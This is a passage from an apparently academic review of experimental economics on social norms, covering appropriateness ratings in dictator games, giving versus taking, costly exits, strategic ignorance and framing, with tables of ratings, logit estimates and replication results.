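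Erkut and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, who asked people for their personal views on fairness before and after they played. Participants who had acted against their earlier views tended to change them to fit what they had done. So people seem to change their own standards more readily than their reports of other people's standards.

### Tipping and punctuality across countries

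A stronger test compares the ratings with norms that are known from elsewhere. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) used differences between countries in customs on tipping and punctuality. They analysed answers from 155 students at an American business school, 46 of them born abroad. Participants rated seven possible tips on a $10 lunch, from nothing to 20 percent, and seven arrival times for a meeting at the library, from ten minutes early to half an hour late. Everyone rated each set three times. In the first two rounds, whose order varied, they tried to match the ratings of another participant at the university and of one born in the same country as themselves. In the third, they gave their personal opinion.

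When trying to match the ratings of people from their own country, students born abroad rated tips below 10 percent as more appropriate than American-born students did. The tip they rated most appropriate was on average 2.9 percentage points lower than the American-born students' choice. For students from countries with lower tips than the United States, the highest-rated tip was 3.1 points larger when they were matching fellow students than when they were matching compatriots. Among all students born abroad, the personally preferred tip was about one point lower than the tip they thought most appropriate at the university. American-born students showed no significant gap between the two.

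The researchers then compared the answers with tipping customs in travel guides and with descriptions of punctuality from business guides and other sources. The correlation between participants' answers about their own country and these sources was 0.40 for tipping, but only 0.15 for punctuality, which was not quite significant (p = 0.064). The difference may be partly because the evidence on punctuality was cruder. For most countries, the researchers could tell only whether people tended to be more or less punctual than Americans.

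These results show that raters can report different norms for different groups, but they are weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate. American-born students rated a tip of nearly 17 percent as most appropriate at their university, while the guides put the American norm at 12 percent. Some of the outside evidence also described what people usually do, which a good measure of what they *should* do need not match exactly. One guide had asked service workers about their average tip, and the American figure for punctuality came from students' estimates of when the average American would arrive. Demand characteristics could also have affected the ratings, because asking the same person about two groups in a row suggests that the answers should differ.

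### Do raters coordinate on something else?

The bonus rewards any successful match, so raters could agree on an answer that has nothing to do with norms. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tried to induce this by adding a row of faces, from frowning to smiling, to the four ratings of a dictator game. In one version, the happiest face, next to "very socially appropriate", was larger than the others. In a pilot, 88 percent of participants chose this large face when their only task was to pick the same face as everyone else.

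The main experiment had 773 raters, enough to detect fairly small distortions. The faces did not detectably change ratings of gifts of up to half the money. But for gifts of $8 or more, the faces raised the share of raters who answered "very socially appropriate" by at least 12 percentage points. For giving away all $10, the share rose from 37 percent without faces to 53 percent with equal-sized faces and 52 percent with the large one. Raters seem to have relied on the faces only where they were unsure of the norm. This effect is uncertain, because Charness and colleagues report that it did not appear in a second study. The published version, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021), covers more than 3,000 participants and concludes that the method is robust, especially where expectations are clear.

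Ratings of dictator games do not look like forecasts of what people will do. If they were forecasts, as a related objection holds, N would be a descriptive norm, and it would be no surprise if it predicted behaviour. Dictators typically give around a fifth of the money, yet 85 percent of the outsiders in Maastricht called a gift of €2 out of €10 inappropriate. More than half of them called giving away everything very appropriate, although dictators seldom do it. Charness and colleagues also cite experiments in which raters did not appear to use other obvious cues, such as a well-known law or information about other people's behaviour. Descriptive norms are harder to separate from norms of appropriateness for customs like tipping, where people largely do what they think they should.

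### What an average can hide

Outsiders in the Maastricht experiment gave handing over all €10 an average rating of 0.21, close to the score for "somewhat socially appropriate". Only 3 percent of them chose that answer, while 55 percent chose "very appropriate" and 32 percent chose "very inappropriate", so the average doesn't represent most outsiders' views.

Researchers can partly deal with this by publishing all the answers, as Krupka and Weber did. But answers may vary widely either because people are unsure what the norm is or because different groups hold different norms. Charness and colleagues describe newer methods that try to separate these causes. Schmidt let each rater spread 100 tokens over the four ratings of an action and paid for every token on the most popular rating, so that unsure raters could hedge. He found that people comply less when the norm is uncertain. Panizza and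 others asked participants to draw as many separate sets of ratings as they thought existed in a population, and then to guess how many people held each. Even for the dictator game, participants drew four to five sets on average.

This disagreement matters because the norm model usually uses the same N for everyone. A dictator who sincerely follows a minority norm will therefore look like someone with a low γ, who knows what is appropriate but cares little about it. This mistake is less likely when comparing gifts of nothing, a little and half, the comparisons that matter most here, because raters agree much more about these than about very large gifts.

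The choice of group matters too. Charness and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats drew on their own party's norms in the matching task only when the experimenters reminded them of their political identity. An N measured in one group, or without such a reminder, may therefore be the wrong one for predicting another group's behaviour.

### Personal norms and social norms

A personal norm is an individual's own judgement of what is right, whatever others think. A social norm, in the sense used so far, is the judgement that people attribute to their group. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, give each its own place in the utility function:

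U(a) = V(money from a) + γS(a) + δP(a)

S(a) is how appropriate the person thinks society considers action a, P(a) is how appropriate the person considers it, and δ is the weight on P(a). If δ is zero, this is Krupka and Weber's model, except that it uses each person's belief about the norm instead of the group's average rating.

Bašić and Verrina had 250 participants in Cologne rate the actions in four games online. The games were a dictator game, a dictator game in which a tax took 40 percent of any gift, an ultimatum game, and a game in which an outsider could pay to punish a selfish dictator. Participants rated each action according to society's opinion and were paid for matching the most common answer. They also rated each action according to their own opinion, without payment. About four weeks later they played the same games for money in a laboratory, which they had not known they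 would do. The delay makes it unlikely that they chose their ratings to justify their actions, or their actions to match their ratings.

Both kinds of rating helped to predict what people chose. Personal norms were a strong predictor in each of the four games, even after allowing for social norms and money. The model with both norms did best in most comparisons, and a model with only personal norms and money did best in nearly all the rest. The experimenters told about half the participants beforehand that they would have to stand up, give their first name and read out their choices. These participants gave more weight to social norms in two of the games and in the four games combined, but about the same weight to personal norms. In a later revision, Bašić and Verrina report that personal norms mattered just as much when even the experimenters could not link choices to people, so participants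 were probably not trying to impress the experimenters.

Catola and colleagues (2021), in *Personal norms in the online public good game*, studied a game in which each person decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone in the group. Personal norms again predicted contributions better than social norms did. Here participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their stated views to fit their contributions. To check for this, the researchers collected ratings from a separate group who had not played.

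The strength of personal norms makes it harder to tell whether people are complying with norms or acting on distributional preferences. Someone who dislikes inequality may well say that an equal split is right and then choose it, in which case P(a) would partly measure a distributional preference. Bašić and Verrina rejected the possibility that participants gave the highest ratings to the actions they most wanted to take, partly because money and social norms still helped to predict choices once personal ratings were in the model. That result shows the ratings do not capture everything people want, but they could still reflect how people want the money distributed. Payoff-equivalent games separate the two explanations better.

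## Do appropriateness ratings predict choices when the payoffs are identical?

Appropriateness ratings predict how choices change between games with identical payoffs, but the clearest test involved only 106 dictators, and the ratings account for less than half of the change it found. In that test, Krupka and Weber had one group rate two dictator games with identical payoffs and another group play them. Someone who cares only about who ends up with how much should make the same choice in both games. Later experiments comparing giving with taking show a difference in the same direction on average, though about half found no significant difference.

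### The bully game

In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In what Krupka and Weber call the "bully" game, both players start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions. To end with $8, for example, the dictator gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game.

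In the matching task described above, 107 people rated the standard game and 92 others rated the bully game. The table gives the average ratings for the divisions that matter most, with the dictator's payoff first.

| Final division | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
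| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Neither give nor take | 0.93 |
| $4, $6 | Give $6 | 0.57 | Give $1 | 0.48 |

In both games, raters considered an equal split the most appropriate choice and keeping everything the least. Their ratings of the divisions in between differed between the games. The most common answer for giving $2 was "somewhat inappropriate", while 55 percent of raters called taking $3 "very inappropriate". For the division that leaves the recipient with $4, the most common answer was "somewhat appropriate" in the giving game and "somewhat inappropriate" in the taking game. The differences were highly significant for all four in-between divisions but only marginally significant for keeping everything, perhaps because its rating of −0.80 was already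 near the bottom of the scale.

Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that behaviour would be more extreme in the bully game. More dictators should split equally, because every division that pays them more has become less appropriate. Among the dictators who still keep more than half, a larger share should take everything, because the ratings fell more for the divisions in between than for keeping everything. The first change raises the recipient's average payoff and the second lowers it, so Krupka and Weber made no simple prediction about the average.

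### What the dictators did

The dictators were Carnegie Mellon students who stayed after large science and mathematics lectures. Fifty-two played the standard game and 54 played the bully game. Each had one envelope of money for themselves and one for the recipient. They went into the hallway one at a time, moved notes between the envelopes as they wished and dropped the recipient's envelope into a sealed box, so nobody could tell who had chosen what.

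Recipients received an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Excluding the nine dictators who gave the recipient more than half, 8 of 48 split the money equally in the standard game and 18 of 49 in the bully game. The share who left the recipient with $1 to $4 fell from 46 to 28 percent.

The increase in equal splits is unlikely to be chance. Krupka and Weber report p < 0.001 from a regression that adjusts for class size, and a simple comparison of the two proportions gives p of about 0.03. There is much weaker evidence that dictators who kept more than half were more likely to take everything in the bully game. Sixteen of 31 did so, compared with 16 of 40 in the standard game. The regression gives p = 0.03 for this difference, but a simple comparison gives about 0.33. The regression's standard errors allow for similarities between students in the same session,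 but this correction can be unreliable with at most 13 sessions.

### The price of appropriateness

Krupka and Weber used the choices to estimate the two weights in the norm model, m for each dollar the dictator keeps and γ for appropriateness. They used a conditional logit model, which assumes that people usually choose actions with high utility but not always the one with the highest. The probability of choosing action a is

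P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)), where u(a) = m × dollars kept + γN(a)

and the sum runs over all eleven actions. If one action's utility is higher than another's by 1, people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The estimates are the values of m and γ that make the observed choices most probable, and they came out at m = 0.656 and γ = 1.858.

With these weights, the utilities of keeping everything and splitting equally are as follows.

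| Game | Keep everything | Split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07 | 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90 |
| Bully | 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.90 = 4.89 | 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01 |

Keeping everything scores higher than splitting equally in the standard game but lower in the bully game, although the money at stake is the same. Both differences are small, so the model predicts a modest shift, with keeping everything about 1.2 times as likely as splitting equally in the standard game and about 0.9 times as likely in the bully game.

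Moving from a very inappropriate action (−1) to a very appropriate one (1) adds 2γ to utility, and each dollar adds m, so the average dictator would give up 2γ/m, or $5.66, to make that move. The norm model explains the change in behaviour by a change in N, with γ the same in both games. Krupka and Weber found no significant difference in γ between the games, but the estimate is imprecise, and γ could have been up to about 65 percent larger in the bully game.

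### How much of the change the ratings explain

Putting all the ratings and both weights into the logit formula gives the predicted share of dictators making each choice. The table compares these predictions with what the dictators did. The percentages are of all dictators, including those who gave more than half.

| Recipient's payoff | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Bully, predicted | Bully, actual |
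|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Average | $2.70 | $2.46 | $2.88 | $3.11 |

The model correctly predicts more equal splits, fewer in-between divisions and almost no change in the share of dictators who keep everything. But it predicts that equal splits will rise by 7 percentage points and that recipients will gain 18 cents, when the actual increases were 18 points and 65 cents. These shortfalls could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in equal splits runs from about 2 to 34 points. However, Krupka and Weber chose the weights to fit these same choices, so this was an easier test than predicting new ones.

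The model also has trouble explaining gifts of $1 to $4. If each dollar is always worth the same, a dictator who maximized utility would either keep everything or split equally. In the standard game, the switch between the two comes when γ is about three times m. Almost half of the dictators in that game gave $1 to $4, which the model can explain only as departures from their best choice. Fehr and Schmidt's linear model has the same problem. Making each extra dollar worth less than the one before would help, but the value would have to fall steeply. For a gift of $3 to be the best choice, the dictator's sixth and seventh dollars would have to be worth more than twice as much, on average, as the eighth, ninth and tenth. Another possible explanation is that people who give $3 consider it more appropriate than the average rater does.

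A single average γ hides other differences between people. Some dictators probably care so little about appropriateness that they would keep everything in either game, and others care so much that they would always split equally. If everyone picked their best action, only people whose γ was between about 2.7 and 3.0 times their m would switch from keeping everything to splitting equally. The average estimate, 2.8, falls in this narrow range, so the order reverses in the worked example. In a population with few people in that range, the same ratings would produce almost no change in behaviour.

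### Other reasons for the difference

The results are evidence against the idea that people choose by a fixed ranking of outcomes, but they do not prove that norms caused the change. Flage discusses two other explanations for differences between giving and taking games. One is that people tend to stick with the starting division, which is an equal split in the bully game but gives the dictator everything in the standard game. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than missing out on the same amount. A dictator who starts with $10 may experience a gift as a loss, while one who starts with $5 may experience not taking as a missed gain.

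Either explanation would lead more people to split equally in the bully game and fewer to keep everything. The share who kept everything was almost the same in the two games, as the norm model predicts. But with about 50 dictators in each game, the true share could have fallen by as much as 19 percentage points, so both explanations remain possible.

Demand characteristics are a less natural explanation here than in List's experiment, because recipients ended up with more money in the version that allowed taking. A dictator could still have taken the equal starting division as a hint that the experimenter thought an equal split was fair.

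### Why List's taking option has the opposite effect

Recipients did better in the bully game, whereas fewer dictators gave money in List's game once they could also take some. The ratings offer an explanation for both results. Krupka and Weber's raters scored giving nothing in List's game at −0.75 when dictators could only give, but at −0.26 when they could also take $1. They also rated gifts of up to $1.50 as significantly more appropriate when dictators could take, while their ratings of gifts of $2.50 or more hardly changed.

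List's extra option made giving nothing seem more appropriate by comparison. The bully game turned giving too little into taking, which raters judged less appropriate. In both games, behaviour moved in the same direction as the ratings. List's extra option also let dictators gain an extra dollar, while the bully game added no such opportunity.

The weights can be used to convert these changes into money. In List's game, the higher rating for giving nothing is worth about 65 cents to the average dictator, using the weights estimated from that experiment. In the bully game, the drop in the appropriateness of keeping everything, relative to an equal split, is worth about 45 cents.

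Raters had only four possible answers, which is one reason for caution. When taking was an option, some may have reserved "very inappropriate" for it and rated giving nothing one step higher, without considering giving nothing any more acceptable. This cannot explain the lower ratings in the bully game, where the range of outcomes did not change.

Most of this evidence comes from Western countries. In *Dictator giving and taking*, Drouvelis tested the taking option with 165 dictators in Botswana and found that it significantly reduced average giving, but by much less than in an earlier Western sample. In the norm model, the smaller drop could mean that the option changes the ratings less in Botswana, or that people there weigh money and appropriateness differently, but we can't tell which from choices alone.

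### Do the weights carry over to other games?

If γ and m describe stable preferences, weights estimated from one experiment should predict behaviour in another. Krupka and Weber estimated the weights separately for three experiments. The estimates imply that dictators would give up $5.66 to choose a very appropriate action over a very inappropriate one in Krupka and Weber's own experiment, $5.68 in one where dictators could avoid the game, and only $2.67 in List's. The combined data from all three experiments, with 359 dictators, give an estimate of $4.95.

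Krupka and Weber conclude that the weights are fairly stable, partly because neither weight differed significantly between experiments when they allowed both to vary. But these tests were imprecise for List's experiment, which contributed only 70 dictators. The gap between $5.66 and $2.67 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the stakes may explain the gap. Dictators had $10 to divide in Krupka and Weber's experiment and $5 in List's, so the price was 57 percent of the stake in the first and 53 percent in the second. People may judge the cost of doing the right thing as a share of the money available. Two experiments are too few to establish this, but it would explain Krupka and Weber's finding that weights from the $10 games predict too much fair behaviour in the $5 games.

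The problem would be worse at high stakes. In a $100 game, splitting equally costs the dictator $50, so someone who would pay at most $5.66 for appropriateness would almost never do it. Krupka and Weber accept that much higher stakes would probably require different weights. Their estimates are therefore useful for comparing small games with similar stakes, but not for predicting how much people will share at very different stakes.

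They also applied the weights to an experiment in which dictators could choose not to find out how their decision would affect the recipient. Combined with new ratings, the weights correctly predicted that many dictators would choose not to know and that fair choices would become less common. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to their own data, because they had not used data from that experiment to estimate the weights.

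### Later tests

The ratings have replicated well. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, collected new ratings of the standard and bully games from 751 American adults online. Raters using the original matching task scored the unequal divisions that favour the dictator 0.22 lower on average in the bully game than in the standard game, close to the 0.19 gap in 2013. Only 3 of the 22 ratings differed significantly from the originals.

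Nearly half of the people assigned to the matching task misunderstood it at first, although they had to answer a comprehension question correctly before continuing. Huffman and colleagues also asked a separate group to rate how socially appropriate each action was, without trying to match anyone. In that group, the gap between the games was larger, at 0.43. Guessing what other people will guess may have made answers less sensitive to the difference between giving and taking. If so, the original ratings understate how much the norm changes, which would help explain why they predict too small a change in behaviour.

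The simpler ratings also fitted the 2013 choices slightly better than the matching ratings did. But they may partly reflect personal opinions, and Huffman and colleagues warn that they could be less reliable on controversial subjects. The study collected no new choices, so it is a replication of the ratings but not the behaviour.

Evidence on behaviour comes mostly from games in which the recipient starts with all the money. Flage excluded the bully game from his meta-analysis because it also allows giving. The gap he found between taking and giving games was about eight percentage points of the money, or 0.26 of a standard deviation. He counted 14 studies in which dictators were more generous when they had to take, 16 with no significant difference and 3 with the opposite result. He left two of those three out of the average because they involved reciprocity or possible punishment, and he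 lists only eight participants for the third.

The many null results are not surprising, because an experiment needs about 230 dictators in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, and most had far fewer. The effect is larger when the players have earned the money or the recipient is a charity. With unearned money, ordinary recipients and normal stakes, Flage's estimate is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably would take about 700 dictators per version. His analysis has no appropriateness ratings for the individual games, so it cannot show whether the effect is larger where the norm changes more.

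Chowdhury and others reported in 2017 that women left recipients notably more money in a taking game than in a giving game, while men did not. von Blanckenburg, Tebbe and Iseke (2023) tried to replicate this difference in *Giving and taking in dictator games*, but found that both men and women allocated similar amounts on average in the two games. Men were more likely than women to respond to the taking version by leaving nothing, which the averages don't show. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed under *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*, but that label refers to the difference between men and women, not to the general effect of taking.

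*The Importance of Peers for Compliance with Norms of Fair Sharing* reports a result that is harder for the norm model to explain. In a large dictator experiment that measured both norms and behaviour, describing the decision as taking rather than giving changed what participants thought the norm was, but did not change how much they shared in the presence of peers. The change in the norm may have been too small to outweigh the money for more than a few people, or the behaviour of peers may have mattered more. Either way, a measured change in the norm is not enough to predict a change in sharing.

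## Why do people who share avoid the choice when they can?

Many people who share in the ordinary dictator game seem to do so reluctantly. If they can leave the game, or avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient, a large fraction do. This is hard to explain if they give because they want the recipient to have the money. They may instead want to look fair to others, to think well of themselves, or to avoid doing something inappropriate. The experiments only partly separate these motives.

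### Leaving for free

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, let some dictators skip the game. Dictators who stayed had $10 to divide as usual, while those who left received $10 and the other participant received nothing and never learned about the game. Most of those who could leave did, and the average amount shared was about half what it was without the option. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, cite an earlier draft in which sharing fell from 61 to 23 percent, though they say that leaving carried a small fee.

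Taking the free exit leaves the dictator with $10 and the recipient with nothing, the same division as staying and keeping everything. Someone who gives $3 in the ordinary game prefers $7 and $3 to $10 and nothing, so they should stay and give $3. Only dictators who would have kept everything should be indifferent about leaving. Distributional models therefore rule out a switch from giving to leaving, even without assuming convexity.

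The norm model allows for people who share to avoid the choice, because Krupka and Weber's raters judged leaving with $10 much less harshly than playing and keeping all $10. Leaving scored −0.07 on average, while keeping everything scored −0.80 in the standard game and −0.82 when the dictator could have left but chose to play. Raters disagreed a lot about leaving, however. "Somewhat inappropriate" was the most common answer, but many chose others.

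These ratings can be combined with the weights estimated from the bully-game experiment (m = 0.656 and γ = 1.858), which were estimated without the exit data. Leaving is worth 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.07 = 6.43, against 5.07 for keeping everything in the standard game and 4.90 for splitting equally. If the ratings of the other actions stay as they were in the standard game, the logit formula implies that about 47 percent of dictators will leave and that average sharing will fall by the same proportion, which is close to the actual drop of about half. But the formula gives some probability to any added option. Even if leaving were rated as badly as playing and keeping everything, it would predict that about 18 percent leave, so the ratings account for only the other 29 or so percentage points of the predicted exit rate.

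### Paying to leave

*What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) tested whether people would give up a dollar to leave a dictator game. Forty dictators at Carnegie Mellon first decided how to divide $10 with a recipient. Before the recipients heard anything about a game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave instead. If the dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never find out about the game. Eleven of the 40 accepted, including 9 of the 27 who had planned to give something.

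Neither selfishness nor concern for the recipient explains leaving with $9. A selfish dictator could have kept $10, and one who was content with $9 could have given the recipient the other dollar. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, keeping $10 gives the dictator more utility than leaving with $9 for every β below 1.

A second experiment tested whether dictators left because of what the recipient would know. Nine of 21 dictators left the ordinary game, but only 1 of 24 left a private version in which recipients never learned that anyone had divided money. The difference is significant (p < 0.01) despite the small groups. Recipients in the private game received any gift as an extra payment for an unrelated task. Dictators probably did not leave just because the $9 offer suggested that they were expected to (a demand characteristic), since the private game included the same offer. They were also not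 simply trying to escape a difficult decision, because they faced the same decision in both versions.

Dana, Cain and Dawes suggest that dictators dislike falling short of what recipients expect. In their model, a dictator who gives g out of $10 has the utility

U = 10 − g − k|e − g|

where e is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects and k is the dislike of departing from it. Suppose that e is $5. A dictator with k = 0.5 would keep everything, for a utility of 7.5, and one with k = 1.5 would give $5, for a utility of 5. Both would do better by leaving, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing, and the utility is then 9.

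The model explains the exits better than the dictators who stayed. In the model, anyone who gives more than $1 has a utility below 9 and should leave, but 26 of 61 dictators across the two ordinary games stayed and gave something. Some of them probably cared about the recipient's money, as Dana, Cain and Dawes accept. In the private game, 13 of 24 dictators gave money even though the recipient would never know where it came from. The average gift there was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, but the difference was not significant.

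Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, also used recipients who did not know they were in an experiment, and hid the dictators' choices from the experimenters as well. They attribute the remaining giving mainly to internal motives, which could be distributional but could equally include a commitment to following a norm even when no one is watching.

The norm model can explain why people pay to leave. If people rated the $9 exit as highly as the free one, the average dictator would value its advantage in appropriateness over keeping everything at about $2.07, more than the dollar it costs. The model can explain the private game only if leaving is little or no more appropriate there than keeping everything. That is plausible, because a dictator who keeps the money in the private game disappoints nobody, but Krupka and Weber did not collect ratings for that version.

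### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let dictators avoid information instead of the game itself. (Krupka and Weber credit this design to Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), but that paper contains only the exit experiments.) In the baseline, the dictator chose between A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and B, which paid each $5. Larson and Capra (2009), in a replication paper with almost the same title, report that 74 percent of the dictators in the original baseline chose B.

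In the other version, a coin toss decided whether the recipient's payoffs were swapped. If they were, A paid the recipient $5 and B paid $1. Dictators always knew their own payoffs and could see the recipient's by clicking a button. About half did not click. When the payoffs had not been swapped, only 37 percent of dictators chose B. Of these dictators, all who had not looked chose A, while 75 percent of those who had looked chose B.

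A dictator who prefers $5 each to $6 and $1 should want to look. With β = 0.7, for example, the dictator's utility is 2.5 from $6 and $1, 5 from $5 each, and 5.3 from $6 and $5. Choosing A without looking gives an average utility of 3.9. A dictator who looks can choose B when the interests conflict and A when they do not, for an average of 5.15. Not looking would be worthwhile only if the click were as unpleasant as losing $1.25.

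Inaction still explains part of the result. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 percent when they had to click either way, and 3 percent when they had to click to remain ignorant. Larson and Capra also required an action either way, by asking dictators to open one of two folders, and 53 percent chose ignorance. But they had only 27 dictators in total, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Grossman's 25 percent.

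The newest large estimate comes from *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covering 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. Avoidance was about as common as in the original experiment, but the drop in altruistic choices was less than half the original 37 points. Results vary between experiments, and at least one close replication found little avoidance.

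### Wanting others to see you as fair

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim published a model in 2009 in which people care about money, about fairness itself, and about how fair others think they are. It can be written as

U = F(money kept, image) + t · G(gift − fair gift)

The weight t is how much the person cares about fairness, and the image is what others infer about t from the gift they see. F rises with both money and image, and G is highest when the gift is fair, which Andreoni and Bernheim take to mean half. Someone who cares slightly less about fairness than those who give half would like to give slightly less, but they also give half because a gift just below that would make them look less fair. The model therefore predicts a cluster of gifts at exactly half and few just below it.

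One experiment made selfish choices harder to detect. A dictator divided $20 with a recipient, but with a known probability a computer replaced the dictator's choice with a fixed low transfer, either nothing or $1. Recipients saw how much they received but not whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it. As the replacement became more likely, more dictators chose the computer's amount themselves and fewer gave half. When the computer's amount was $1, their low transfers clustered at $1 instead of zero.

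An example with invented numbers illustrates the reason. If the computer never intervenes, a recipient who gets nothing knows that the dictator chose it. If the computer imposes a zero three-quarters of the time and 30 percent of dictators would give nothing, 75 percent of recipients get nothing because of the computer and another 7.5 percent because of the dictator. For a recipient who gets nothing, the chance that the dictator's selfish choice was the cause is then only about 9 percent.

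In their simplest form, none of the rival explanations predicts this result. For someone who cares only about outcomes, the computer makes every choice matter less, but the best choice stays the same. In the norm model, giving should become more common if appropriateness depends on the choice itself. With a three-quarters chance of replacement, choosing to give $10 costs only $2.50 on average but is still appropriate. The norm model could explain the opposite result only if people rated selfish choices as less inappropriate when nobody could detect them.

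The two models can also be combined. Andreoni and Bernheim assume what the fair gift is and allow that it may differ between settings. Krupka and Weber suggest that appropriateness ratings could identify the fair gift.

### Wanting to think well of oneself

Social image does not fully explain this avoidance either. Dana, Weber and Kuang ran another version of their game in which a computer chose between the fair and unfair options at random if the dictator took too long. The recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had decided. Van der Weele and colleagues report that 7 of 29 dictators let the computer decide, although they had ample time to choose. Of the 22 who chose for themselves, 12 (55 percent) picked the unfair division, compared with 26 percent of dictators in the baseline.

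Those 12 may have been relying on the recipient not knowing whether they or the computer had chosen. The seven who waited had the same protection and could have taken the $6 for certain, but they accepted a 50% chance of it instead. Waiting did not further protect their image with the recipient, so they may have wanted to avoid seeing themselves as having chosen the unfair division. Seven is a small number, though, and some may just have been slow.

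Self-image can also explain Grossman's results. People can excuse not clicking as a lack of curiosity more easily than they can excuse clicking a button to stay ignorant. But the same pattern would appear if people accepted the default, or if they considered deliberate ignorance less appropriate than passive ignorance.

The excuses may matter less when the other person has done something to deserve a response. Van der Weele and colleagues put the same timer into a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides whether to return some. They also used it in a game where the second player could punish the first for taking money. The timer had no detectable effect on returning money or punishing, and the computer made only 2 of 256 decisions. They conclude that reciprocity is more stable than generosity in the dictator game. Later trust-game experiments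 with other excuses found more selfish choices, so their conclusion may not hold generally.

### Which explanation fits which result?

The table compares each explanation in its simplest form with the main findings.

| Finding | Fixed ranking of outcomes | Social image | Self-image | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing falls when leaving is free | No | Yes | Only if leaving feels less selfish than keeping the money | Yes, as the ratings predict |
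| Dictators pay to leave the ordinary game but not the private one | No | Yes | No, unless self-image depends on disappointing someone | Only if ratings depend on what the recipient knows |
| Dictators avoid free information and then choose selfishly | No | Partly, if the recipient cannot tell who looked | Yes | Yes, as the ratings predict |
| Dictators hide behind a computer's low transfers | No | Yes | No | Only if ratings excuse hidden choices |
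| Some dictators give when the recipient cannot know of the gift | Yes | No, if the experimenter cannot see it either | Yes | Yes |

No single explanation in the table accounts for every result without extra assumptions. Probably some dictators care about the recipient's money or about the norm even in private, and others give mainly because someone will know.

A better test would have one group rate how appropriate it is to keep the money, and to leave, in the public and private versions of the same game. Another group would play them, with choices hidden from the experimenters. If dictators left only the public game but the ratings were the same in both, the result would favour social image over the norm model. If the ratings changed along with the exits, the norm model would predict the behaviour, but the norm itself might be a rule against letting people down when they know about it.

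Separating self-image from appropriateness is harder, because people presumably judge themselves by some standard of what is appropriate. Researchers could collect ratings of both personal and social norms weeks before a hidden-information game in which nobody else could discover who had looked. If dictators' personal norms predicted looking and social norms did not, self-image would be the better explanation. If social norms still predicted looking after controlling for personal norms, people would seem to follow shared norms even when neither their reputation nor their personal norms require it.

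## Does changing only the words change how much people share?

Changing the name of an ordinary dictator game has no detectable effect on giving, but some other wording changes affect choices a lot. Dictators are more generous when the instructions call keeping the money "stealing", and many people switch between an equal and an unequal division depending on which one the instructions call fair. In the best-controlled of these experiments, only the description differs, so neither the payoffs nor the actions can explain a change in choices. Some researchers call preferences language-based when they depend on the words that describe the options as well as on what the options pay.

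### Names that make no difference

In 2013, Anna Dreber, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and David Rand reported three large experiments in which they renamed the dictator game. In one, they also relabelled the dictator's actions. Neither change detectably affected how much dictators gave. The p-values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the game's name, and the p-value for the action labels was 0.93.

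*Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) also found no effect of framing on how much dictators shared. In one version, the dictator held the money and could transfer some to the recipient. In the other, the recipient held it and the dictator could transfer some from the recipient. The instructions avoided words such as "give" and "take", and the experimenters doubled whatever the dictator gave or left to the recipient. This design changes the action as well as the description, so it does not test wording alone.

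Generosity did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.70), but each had only 48 dictators. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.57 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, and that is more than twice the average effect in Flage's meta-analysis. The three experiments by Dreber and others are therefore better evidence that neutral changes in wording have little effect.

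### Why other games prove less

Goerg and colleagues ran the same comparison in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time how much to help each other at their own expense. Players cooperated more than twice as much when they could give their own money to the other player as when they could take the other player's money (p < 0.001). In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, people cooperated more when the same game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game".

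The words may have changed only what players expected of each other, in which case these results would be consistent with fixed distributional preferences. Suppose two players each have 10 cents and can either keep the money or give it up so that the other player receives 20 cents. For a player with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β both equal to 0.5, the four possible outcomes have the following utilities.

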